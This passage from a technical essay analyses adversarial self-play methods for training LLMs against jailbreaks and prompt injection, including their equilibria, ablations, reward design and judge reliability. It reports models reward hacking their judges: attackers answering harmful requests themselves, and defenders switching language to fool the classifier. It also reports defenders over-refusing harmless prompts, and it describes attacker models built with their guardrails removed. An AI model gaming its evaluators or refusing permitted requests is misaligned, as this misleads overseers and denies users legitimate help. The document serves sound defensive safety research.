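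A mixture also poses a safety problem because users can retry a prompt. Suppose one saved copy in ten is vulnerable to a certain jailbreak. Each attempt then has only a 10% chance of success, but a user who sends the same prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching a vulnerable copy at least once.

Munos and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each update, the model plays against a blend of its current self and the reference model, which damps the chase in much the same way as the penalty above. After $T$ updates, the remaining distance from the equilibrium satisfies

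$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{8}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\pi^*_\tau$ is the equilibrium of the game with that penalty included. With $\tau=0.1$, the bound is 0.8 after 1,000 updates, and getting it down to 0.01 takes about 80,000. Training may do much better than a worst-case bound, but the guarantee is weak for runs as short as AdvGame's.

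The equilibrium in this result is also that of the penalised game, so the reference model still biases it. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by moving the reference. The method approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, makes the point it reaches the new reference, and repeats. In the $xy$ game with a penalty of 0.1, each move cuts the distance from the true equilibrium roughly tenfold. Between moves, each update multiplies the error by at most $1/(1+\eta\alpha)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ the penalty strength, provided that $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$. $L$ measures how sharply the slopes change as the players move. It equals 1 for $xy$, so the penalised run above used the largest step size that the theorem allows.

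The reference's effect depends on how often it moves. If it moved after every update, it would always be where the players already are and would exert no pull on them. GPO's reference moves after each round, so it may not stop a slow cycle over many rounds.

Cai and colleagues list SPPO as having average-iterate guarantees, and INPO, COMAL and MPO as having last-iterate guarantees. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier last-iterate results show convergence only to the equilibrium of the penalised game. *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, or *EGPO* (2025), applies the look-ahead step to the same problem.

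The proofs for Nash-MD and MPO rest on assumptions that a real training run does not satisfy. They assume that a policy is a table of probabilities that the update can adjust individually, and that the win rate of each answer is known exactly. They also require the game to have no misleading local optima, which is true for tables of probabilities but generally not for the weights of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to practice by proving a guarantee for parametrised policies that holds with high probability. It also identifies a possible stability limit in plain self-play and addresses it by adding a stabilising procedure around the self-play updates.

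Wang and colleagues depart from their theory when they train real models, because they cannot tell when a model has reached the penalised equilibrium. Instead, they move the reference after a fixed number of updates. This still seems to help, since a moving reference beat a fixed one in their tests. They also trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on safety prompts and scored it with a cost model that gives safer answers lower numbers. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 6.37 to −11.38 after three rounds of self-play, but only to −4.18 after training on the same number of prompts without self-play. They attribute the difference to overfitting, because a model that always meets the same opponent learns little beyond how to beat it.

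Munos and colleagues found something similar in text summarisation. Their judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, preferred the self-play model to one trained against a fixed opponent 79% of the time. The best results came from training against a blend of the current model and a modest share of the original. One model trained this way beat the pure self-play model 59% of the time. They did not tune each method separately, so the exact margins deserve little weight. Neither experiment involved an attacker that adapted to the finished model.

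### An opponent that is last round's model

SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows how a self-play method can settle. In each round, the model's opponent is its version from the previous round. For each prompt, training makes the human-written answer in the dataset more likely and the opponent's answer less likely. Cai and colleagues describe the process as iterative self-distillation.

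Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people give answer A 70% of the time while the model gives each answer half the time. In 35% of comparisons the human answer is A and the model's is B, which pushes the model towards A. In 15% the answers are reversed, which pushes it towards B. Overall, the model moves towards A. Once it also gives A 70% of the time, each kind of comparison comes up 21% of the time and the pushes cancel. SPIN therefore stops changing the model when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones.

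A real model may stop improving earlier, for lack of data or capacity, but its target stays fixed. SPIN is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker and a defender will settle, even though Cai and colleagues put both kinds of method in the same class. The human answers also limit how good the model can become. If the dataset contains no good responses to a new style of jailbreak, playing against an earlier version of the model will not supply them.

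### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that the AdvGame objective has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They treat the defender as a table with a separate entry for every situation, where a situation consists of a prompt $x$, the seed request $s$ behind it and the seed's class $c$ (harmful or harmless). The best entry has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

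The defender's reward $R_{\text{def}}$ raises or lowers the reference model's probability for each answer $y$, and $\beta$ again sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. Suppose a safe answer earns 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and the reference model answers safely once in 1,000 attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in AdvGame, the best defender answers safely about 96% of the time.

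This formula doesn't include the attacker's strategy. The attacker decides how often each prompt comes up, but not what the best answer to it is. Each entry has a fixed loss, like $x^2/2$ in the first example, so the defender's target stays the same when the attacker changes strategy. One could fill in the defender table first and then work out the best attacks against it. The KL penalty gives each of these problems a single best solution, and together the solutions form the unique equilibrium.

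The argument is sound for tables, but, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, the trained defender differs from the table because it sees only the prompt and has to infer whether the seed was harmful. Suppose a prompt could come from either kind of seed, and the reference model is equally likely to help or deflect. Helping earns 1 if the seed was harmless, deflecting earns 1 if it was harmful, and the wrong choice earns 0. If 40% of the seeds behind this prompt are harmful, the best defender helps 88% of the time. If 60% are harmful, it helps only 12% of the time.

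The attacker can shift that share by writing the prompt more often for one kind of seed. It gains from harmful seeds when the defender helps and from harmless seeds when the defender deflects, as in the $xy$ game. AdvGame's check on the meaning of each rewrite limits the problem to ambiguous prompts, and the KL penalties dampen it somewhat. But the defender's best answer to such a prompt still depends on how often the attacker writes it for each kind of seed.

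The table also leaves out generalisation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and an AdvGame run produces at most 64,000 attacks. A defender that was a table would learn nothing about any prompt outside those 64,000. Developers train against an attacker because practice on a few attacks can improve the defender's answers to many others, since a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt.

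When prompts share weights, the defender's best weights again depend on the attacker. For example, a single weight $w$ might control the answers to prompts A and B, with an ideal value of 0 for A and 1 for B, and a loss equal to the squared distance from the ideal. If the attacker sends only B and the defender trains to completion, $w$ becomes 1. The attacker's best move is then to switch to A, the defender retrains to 0, and the cycle can repeat forever. Small simultaneous updates would settle at 0.5, because the squared loss damps the oscillation. Keeping old attacks in the training data, as *DACE* does, should also help, since the defender then has to handle both prompts at once. But even at 0.5, neither prompt gets its ideal answer, whereas in the table every prompt does.

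*On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) points to a general problem, which is that the solution of such a game can be described without having an algorithm that reaches it. AdvGame's update rules require each model to train against the other's equilibrium policy, which nobody knows. Paulus and colleagues use the current models as their "best guess", so each model still trains against an opponent that keeps changing. They also borrow from look-ahead methods by judging each attack against the better of the defender's two answers, as though the defender had already improved a little. The Nash-MD proof does not cover this setup because it assumes a fixed preference model, whereas in AdvGame each model's game changes whenever the other model does.

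## How much do training choices change the result?

The equilibrium argument for AdvGame leaves many practical choices open, and Paulus and colleagues tested several of them on Qwen2.5-7B. In the full method, a judge compares pairs of texts, and both models are trained on its verdicts with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a loss that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other one. The texts come from a copy of each model whose weights are a moving average of that model's recent weights. The table shows the results of changing these parts. All three benchmarks are fixed collections of jailbreak prompts.

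| Version | HarmBench (ASR) | WildJailbreak (ASR) | DAN (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before AdvGame | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current model writes the texts, no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO version | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Removing the averaging weakened the defense most on WildJailbreak, where the full method cut the attack success rate by 61 points and the version without averaging cut it by only 20. That result is worse than Self-RedTeam's 41.1% on the same test. ArenaHard, a benchmark of general helpfulness, would not have revealed the problem, since the score was 60.6 without averaging and 61.3 with it.

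Paulus and colleagues give a single figure for each version, without error bars, and don't mention repeating any run with a different random seed. A 41-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but a small gap could be. For example, a variant of AdvGame with a squared loss scored 7.8% on WildJailbreak and 13.0% on DAN, against 8.5% and 10.3% for the full method, and we can't tell from one run of each which is better. Repeating runs matters more here than in ordinary training, because the two models may cycle instead of converging, in which case the final defender may depend on when the run stops.

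### Averaging the models that write the texts

After each update, AdvGame moves the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ part of the way towards the newest weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it a "decay rate", which usually means the share of the old average kept at each update. On that reading, each update takes only 5% of the new average from the newest model, so the average lags about 19 updates behind. This formula as written instead gives the newest model 95% of the weight, which leaves almost no averaging and a lag of about a twentieth of an update. The first reading seems more likely, since such a short lag could hardly explain a 41-point difference.

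Averaging is meant to reduce the noise that small batches add to each update. If the weights vary at random around a steady value, this kind of average varies only about 16% as much, so each player trains against an opponent that changes smoothly. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained without averaging may overfit to recent changes.

But averaging also makes each player respond to where its opponent used to be. In the $xy$ game described earlier, the slopes are exact, so averaging has no noise to remove and only adds delay. If each player responds to a moving average that gives 5% weight to the other's newest position at each update, the distance from the equilibrium after 100 updates is about 20, compared with 1.64 without averaging. Averaging is therefore not a general cure for cycling, but it should help when noise is a bigger problem than cycling or when something else damps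 the cycling.

The same change had the opposite effect on the GRPO version of AdvGame:

| WildJailbreak (ASR) | Averaged model writes the texts | Current model writes the texts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | 55.6% | 22.3% |

With GRPO, averaging left the defender less safe than the original model on HarmBench (33.6%) and DAN (63.7%). Paulus and colleagues say only that GRPO seems to need texts that reflect the model's most recent behaviour.

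The DPO loss offers a likely explanation. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[d(y_w)-d(y_l)\big]$$

Here $d(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares how likely the model and the reference model are to give answer $y$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 when $m$ is 0 and about 0.05 when $m$ is 3. If an out-of-date model wrote the two answers and the current model has already learned which is better, training on the pair barely changes the current model.

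GRPO lacks this brake, because the size of its update depends on how a text scored against others in its group. It also estimates how to improve the model from samples of the model's current behaviour, so texts written by an older version bias the estimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a version of GRPO that corrects for this by weighting each token by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to the model that wrote it. The method also caps this correction, which suits texts that are only slightly out of date.

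Averaging may also help AdvGame simply because the algorithm returns the averaged defender at the end of training instead of the newest one. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of steadier training from the benefit of smoothing the final model.

### Scores, comparisons and noise

In the full method, the judge sees two answers side by side. In the version with separate scores, it grades each answer in its own call, and the higher grade wins. In the sample instructions published by Paulus and colleagues, the judge gives grades from 0 to 10 even in the side-by-side version, so the main difference is whether it can see both answers at once. A judge that sees one answer at a time may be strict in one call and lenient in the next, so the weaker answer can win. It is more likely to apply the same standard when it grades both together.

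The training curves did not show the problem. With separate scores, both players' rewards on validation prompts looked better than with the full method, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was more than three times as high. The curves were not comparable because each run's rewards came from its own judge. Paulus and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

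GRPO is especially sensitive to noisy scores because it rescales them within each group of answers to the same prompt. If four answers are equally good but the judge gives them 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, GRPO turns these scores into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. It would produce the same values for answers that really differ in quality, with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Meaningless differences in score can therefore change the model as much as real ones.

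When two answers are equally good, a side-by-side comparison picks the winner at random. But if each answer wins half the time, the DPO loss is lowest when $m$ is 0, so these random verdicts pull the model back towards the reference model's preference between the two. In GRPO, only the separate KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model.

Even so, the table of AdvGame versions probably makes GRPO look worse than it is. The GRPO version differs from the full method in more than its update rule. It also scores answers separately rather than side by side, and uses texts from the current model. A fairer comparison is with the version that keeps DPO but scores answers separately. GRPO does better than that version on WildJailbreak, worse on DAN and about the same on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO with side-by-side judging, which made the defender safer but noticeably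 less useful. They do not claim GRPO must do worse, and they suggest better settings or rewards might help it.

The ranking also changes with the model. On Llama 3.1, the GRPO defender had the lowest attack success rates, at 1.7% on HarmBench, 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, compared with 7.4%, 6.4% and 42.0% for the full method. But it complied with only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which resemble jailbreaks. The original model complied with 98.8% of them and the full method with 69.9%. Much of the GRPO defender's apparent safety may come from refusing more often.

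Bullwinkel and colleagues had more success with GRPO. They report that their defenders reach competitive safety while keeping their general abilities. One of their changes is to how they combine the attacker's rewards. The attacker earns one score for how harmful the defender's answer is and another for the quality of the attack prompt, including its faithfulness to the original request. If a developer adds the scores before normalising them, the one that varies more dominates. The example below has four attack prompts for the same seed.

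| Attack prompt | Harm score | Prompt score | Result if added first | Result if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −1.15 | −1.41 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.15 | +1.41 |

If the scores are added before they are normalised, training strongly favours B over C, although B drew nothing harmful from the defender and C drew a little. Normalising each score separately makes training favour them equally. But a difference of 0.1 may be noise, and separate normalisation magnifies it.

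GRPO may have worked for Bullwinkel and colleagues partly because they used alternating updates, but their method differs from AdvGame in too many other ways to tell. *MAGIC* also combines GRPO with alternating updates.

### Rewarding the attacker for the right failures

Paulus and colleagues objected to a zero-sum game because the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. The table shows how, using made-up grades for three responses to a harmful seed. "Deflecting" means redirecting the user to safe, related information, which is what the AdvGame defender should do with a harmful request.

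| Defender's response | Grade for deflecting | Grade for complying | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a negated reward, the attacker gets as much reward when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives harmful help. Gibberish may also be much easier to obtain, since a confusing prompt can produce it even in a model that would never give dangerous instructions. The defender would then train mostly on confusing prompts and little on the disguised requests that matter.

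AdvGame swaps the attacker's goals instead. The defender's reward is its grade for deflecting on harmful seeds and for complying on harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the grade for the defender doing the opposite in each case, so the attacker gets no reward for producing gibberish.

The argument against negating the reward is convincing, but Paulus and colleagues report no run that changes this choice alone. In the closest comparison, the GRPO version of AdvGame scores 22.3% on WildJailbreak and Self-RedTeam scores 41.1%. Self-RedTeam negates the reward, but it also uses one model for both roles, so either difference could explain the gap.

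La Malfa and colleagues identify another weakness in the zero-sum game. In Self-RedTeam's theory, a bare refusal always scores zero. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can score above zero, a defender that refuses everything can't gain by changing, and the attacker can't push the score any lower, so the two are at a Nash equilibrium. The same attacker is also at equilibrium with an ideal defender that would answer every harmless question perfectly. At either equilibrium the attacker never sends a harmless question, so training can't distinguish the two defenders. The safety guarantee applies to both, so it doesn't rule out a defender that refuses everything.

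Developers prevent this by including harmless seeds and rewarding the defender for answering them. In *MAGIC*, the defender earns $h$ for a safe response and loses $h$ for an unsafe one. Refusals are always safe, so a defender could earn the maximum from that reward alone by refusing everything. *MAGIC* therefore adds $r$ when the defender correctly chooses whether to refuse and subtracts $r$ when it chooses wrongly. Refusing a harmless request then earns $h-r$, while answering it earns $h+r$.

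Other reward schemes also score some safe answers higher than others. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, give the defender 1 for a safe and helpful answer, 0 for a bare refusal and −1 for an unsafe answer. AdvGame's judge gives a plain refusal of a harmful request 3 to 5 out of 10, and an excellent redirection 8 to 10. Tan and colleagues found that their defenders kept their reasoning ability even though the training data contained no reasoning exercises. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 71.67 on a mathematics competition before training and 71.56 afterwards. The researchers suspect the reward for helpful answers is the reason. But their tests of general ability cover mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about whether the defender refuses harmless requests that look alarming.

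A well-designed reward also needs an attacker able to make use of it. Under the full AdvGame method, compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen, but from 98.8% to 69.9% on Llama. Paulus and colleagues blame Llama's larger drop on its weaker attacker, which they think produced too few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Adding such prompts to the training data by hand is a known remedy, but the researchers left it out so that the results would reflect only the game between the two models.

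### Choosing what the penalty protects

For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues found a way to stop the KL penalty from preserving the reference model's faults. An ideal defender would respond to a document containing a hidden instruction exactly as the original model responds to the document without it. Nobody has such a defender, but developers can easily imitate its answers in training by running the original model on the clean document, which they still have because they inserted the injection.

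Their loss, SecPO, therefore changes only one input to DPO. The model in training reads the injected document $x_{\text{inj}}$, while the reference model reads the clean one, $x_{\text{clean}}$:

$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

For each example, SecPO pushes the weights in the same direction as DPO but with a different strength. If an injection shifts the original model's preference towards the bad answer by 50 on the logarithmic scale, then with $\beta=0.1$ the SecPO margin is always 5 below the DPO margin. When the DPO margin reaches 5, DPO's update strength has fallen to about 0.007, while SecPO's is still 0.5. SecPO therefore keeps training more strongly on the examples where injections affected the original model most.

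Across three adaptive attacks, SecPO cut the attack success rate by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO. The training change is small enough to add to an existing program, but it works only if the attack can be removed from the input. A harmful request from a user has no clean version that the defender should answer instead.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, because training makes whatever the judge rewards more common. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt share a flaw that the judge mistakes for quality, so it scores them 1 and all other answers 0.5. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the best defender gives a policy that produces a flawed answer 60% of the time.

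Simple automatic scoring rules can also give wrong results. One benchmark that Chen and colleagues used gives each injected instruction a "witness word", which should appear in the response only if the model followed the injection. The official rule counts an attack as successful if that word appears anywhere, even inside another word, so "indicate" counts as containing "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that the rule had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. In that sample, this error alone would raise the measured success rate by 6.5 percentage points.

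They replaced the rule with nine judgements, three from each of three language models, and counted an attack as successful only if all nine agreed. This method made no errors on the same 1,024 responses. Requiring unanimity makes false alarms rare but could miss real successes. If each judgement recognised 98% of successful attacks and errors were independent, all nine would agree on only 83% of them. The audit found no such misses, but that is weak evidence if few of the 1,024 attacks really succeeded.

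Using nine votes is practical when testing a finished model but takes a lot of compute during training. By the earlier estimate for AdvGame on Qwen, replacing each judge call with nine would raise the total computation about fivefold. Voting also can't remove errors that all the judges share.

It helps to test the defender with a different judge from the one used to train it. Paulus and colleagues do this, using GPT-4o for their safety benchmarks. *MAGIC* uses the safety classifier Qwen3Guard both to supply training rewards and, by default, to score the finished models. If the defender learned to exploit a blind spot in the classifier, the test would probably miss it. *MAGIC* does compare Qwen3Guard's judgements with GPT-4o's, which should reveal some of these errors.

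### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may become less reliable as the attacker and defender produce text unlike its training data. Tan and colleagues therefore train the judge as a third player. Their method repeatedly updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge. The judge learns from examples in the latest rounds to sort responses into unsafe answers, bare refusals, and safe, helpful answers.

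The judge is trained on labels that a panel of other models produces by majority vote. Unlike the other two players, it gets no reward for beating an opponent. The outside labels give it a useful fixed point of reference, but it also learns the mistakes that the panel's models share.

Training raised the judge's accuracy on a test set of 3,000 responses from 48.2% to 56.2% with 4 billion parameters, from 54.9% to 64.3% with 8 billion, and from 97.0% to 98.2% with 14 billion. The judge's size mattered much more than the training. Even after training, the 8-billion-parameter judge mislabelled more than a third of the responses. Real cases may be harder to judge, because Tan and colleagues kept only test items on which two labelling methods agreed.

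Their experiments don't show how much a trainable judge improves the defender. They tried removing the closed loop, the penalty for repetitive attacks and the extra target models, but never froze the judge while leaving everything else unchanged. They also warn that errors can grow in a closed loop, since a wrong judgement shapes the next attacks and answers, which become the judge's training data.

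*The Alignment Waltz* (2025), which Paulus and colleagues discuss as related work, also trains a judge alongside the defender, but in a collaborative game. This rewards the judge for helping the defender improve, rather than for finding its mistakes as an attacker would.

### How training collapses

*MAGIC* reports that Llama 3.1, used as an attacker without preparation, often refuses to rewrite harmful requests because of its own safety training. The paper's remedy is to train the model first on example rewrites in 20 styles, each with a written explanation of the reasoning. For their Llama runs, Paulus and colleagues instead started the attacker from a version of the model with its safety guardrails removed. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that uncensored models do not automatically make good attackers and still need training against a defender.

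Reasoning before each attack can help or hinder the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise that the task is adversarial and censor themselves, or reason for so long that they lose focus. They added a reward for concise reasoning that stays on task. *MAGIC* has its attacker reason in a hidden passage, but found that requiring the same format from the defender reduced the defender's general ability. In AdvGame, an attacker without the reasoning format gave slightly better results overall, so the extra text may not be worth generating there.

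Other attackers learn to attack but end up using only one kind of attack. Tan and colleagues compared four ways of training an attacker. The diversity score in the table is close to 0 when the attacker keeps writing nearly the same prompt. Nemotron Nano is the weaker of the two target models.

| Attacker training | Diversity | ASR on Nemotron Nano | ASR on Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
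| Closed loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither safeguard repeated fixed templates. It almost always beat the weaker model but rarely if ever beat Llama, the stronger one. (The text of *TriPlay-RL* gives its success rate on Llama as 2.8%, which seems to come from the wrong row of the table.) A developer who watched only the success rate on the weaker model would have chosen the worst of the four attackers. But even the best attacker rarely succeeded against Llama.

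The closed loop increased attack diversity much more than the penalty did, presumably because the attacker has to find new tricks once the defender learns to resist the old ones. But in GPO, most of the safety gain came from the diversity reward, even though the defender was adapting there too. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attacks become less varied during GRPO training, and two recent techniques did not prevent this. An adapting opponent evidently doesn't guarantee varied attacks. The attacker may have to adapt slowly enough to keep exploring, or the defender may have to learn quickly enough to stop each trick from working.

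Both the attacker and the defender can also score well without doing their job. In multi-turn training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the defender to do so. Their program now gives an attack prompt a score of zero if it contains features typical of an answer, such as numbered lists or code blocks. It also gives a defender zero if more than 30% of the letters in its response to an English request are non-Latin, since changing language can fool the judge. These checks take little compute and are predictable, but each one catches only a trick the developers already know about.

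A run can also stall when the defender becomes much stronger than the attacker, because a GRPO attacker learns nothing from harm scores when all its attempts fail equally. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone before the joint run so that the defender does not dominate. They also score prompt quality separately, so the attacker can still learn when no attack succeeds. Tan and colleagues have no mechanism for keeping their three players evenly matched, and they warn that training could become unstable if one player improves much faster or slower than the others.

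## What changes when one model plays both attacker and defender?

A developer might hope to keep the attacker and defender evenly matched by using one model for both. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues assign both roles to one model through two instructions, one to rewrite a seed request as an attack and the other to reply to a user. Sharing the weights saves a lot of memory, but critics argue that it weakens the attacker.

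### How Self-RedTeam works

In either role, the model writes a private reasoning passage and then a public answer. The defender sees only the attacker's public answer, and the judge ignores the reasoning of both. Half the seeds go straight to the defender, so it also trains on plain requests.

The judge is WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. As in *MAGIC*, the defender gains or loses $h$ depending on whether its response is safe, and gains or loses $r$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The table uses $h=2$ and $r=1$ for illustration.

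| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −3 | 3 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | 1 |

Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns one if its rewrite stays in the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. This check is looser than AdvGame's because a rewrite that replaces one harmful request with an unrelated harmful one still passes.

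Self-RedTeam then normalises the scores separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important. Suppose four attacks score −3, −3, −3 and −1, so the defender scores 3, 3, 3 and 1. The average of all eight scores is zero, so normalising them together would put every attack below average, and training would discourage even the one that worked. Normalising the attack scores separately gives −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73.

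The full method also mixes in 30,000 examples of the original model's own answers to harmless and everyday requests to preserve its conversational ability. The table shows what these examples and the hidden reasoning contribute. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's, and the compliance column shows how often the model complies with harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

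| Model and version | WildJailbreak (ASR) | Harmless compliance | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7 |
| Self-play, hidden reasoning | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Hidden reasoning and everyday examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1 |
| Llama 8B, original | 67.5% | 98.4% | 24.7 |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 23.3 |
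| Self-play, hidden reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 17.7 |
| Hidden reasoning and everyday examples | 21.4% | 93.6% | 21.4 |

Without hidden reasoning, Llama refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts. On Qwen, the version without reasoning does about as well as the full method and is safer on WildJailbreak. The everyday examples restore much or all of the lost conversational ability, but they also make both models more vulnerable to attacks.

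Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, mostly for the optimiser's extra numbers, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training a second model as the other player would need another 112 gigabytes. Self-RedTeam trains only one copy and uses one text-generation program for both roles. Liu and colleagues fit everything, including the judge, on four H200s by moving models on and off the processors as needed. A run takes two to four hours.

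### What the theorem proves

The earlier safety theorem, that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt, concerns a simpler game than the one used in training. In the simpler game, the defender's reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns a reward $R(x,y)$ between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives $-R(x,y)$. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a bare refusal scores exactly 0. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could always send that prompt, giving the defender a reward of −1, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything.

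The proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. If a good redirection scores 0.5, a defender that redirects a harmful request two-thirds of the time and gives harmful help the rest of the time averages exactly 0. This defender can still be part of an equilibrium if the attacker sends only other prompts, on which no reply scores higher than a refusal. Liu and colleagues ran their fixed safety benchmarks with the randomness turned off, so those tests might not expose such a defender.

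The theorem also gives no reason to expect that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They are somewhat encouraged that the defender's responses to its own attacker become almost 100% harmless, but that could also happen if the attacker is weak. In their benchmarks, 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training, whereas none would succeed at the theorem's equilibrium.

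"Safe" here also means safe according to the judge. To check whether training had only exploited WildGuard's quirks, Liu and colleagues trained another Qwen model with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. The new model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of eleven safety and compliance measures. This is good evidence that the gains don't just reflect a quirk of one classifier, but it can't rule out mistakes that both classifiers make. With GPT-4o as the judge, Paulus and colleagues also found a large improvement on WildJailbreak, but none on DAN, where the rate stayed at 36.3%.

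### Can the defender simply refuse everything?

La Malfa and colleagues are right that the theorem's simple game has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. But the game used in training has different rewards, and a defender that always refuses is not at equilibrium there.

In the reward table above, an attacker facing that defender loses 3 on each harmful prompt and only 1 on each harmless one, so it does best by sending harmless prompts. The defender can then raise its reward from 1 to 3 by answering them.

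These rewards support a stronger theorem than the published one. Suppose that some defender could refuse every harmful prompt and safely answer every harmless one. It would earn $h+r$, the maximum, against any attacker, so the equilibrium defender must also average $h+r$ against the equilibrium attacker. If it scored lower on any other prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Every equilibrium defender, including one that randomizes its responses, must therefore handle every prompt correctly according to the judge's labels. This argument omits the KL penalty, which pulls the defender back towards the original model.

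Liu and colleagues connect their theorem to the training rewards differently. They treat the additional goals as constraints on what each player may do, and argue that the original proof still applies. But that proof relies on a defender that always refuses, and one of the constraints forbids refusing harmless requests. The argument above avoids this problem by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that answers harmless requests.

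A training run that stops before reaching equilibrium can still produce a defender that refuses far too much, as happened in the Llama run without reasoning.

### Does improving the defender weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is that, with shared weights, every update to the defender also changes the attacker. They define the two objectives as

$$J_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\qquad J_A(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$$

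where the same weights $\theta$ produce both the attack $x$ and the reply $y$. They then give the combined update as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the second makes the attacks that drew them less likely.

This formula doesn't follow from the definitions. Since $J_A = -J_D$, their full gradients cancel and the model would never change. To get the formula, each role has to learn only from the text it wrote, so the defender's gradient must leave out how the weights affect the attack, and the attacker's must leave out how they affect the reply. Self-RedTeam does train this way, because it applies each role's score only to that role's words, so the formula describes the method correctly apart from the extra rewards and penalties.

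A corrected derivation separates the effect of sharing weights from the ordinary effect of facing a better opponent. Let $g_D$ be the defender's part of the update and $g_A$ the attacker's. After a small defender step of size $\eta$, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

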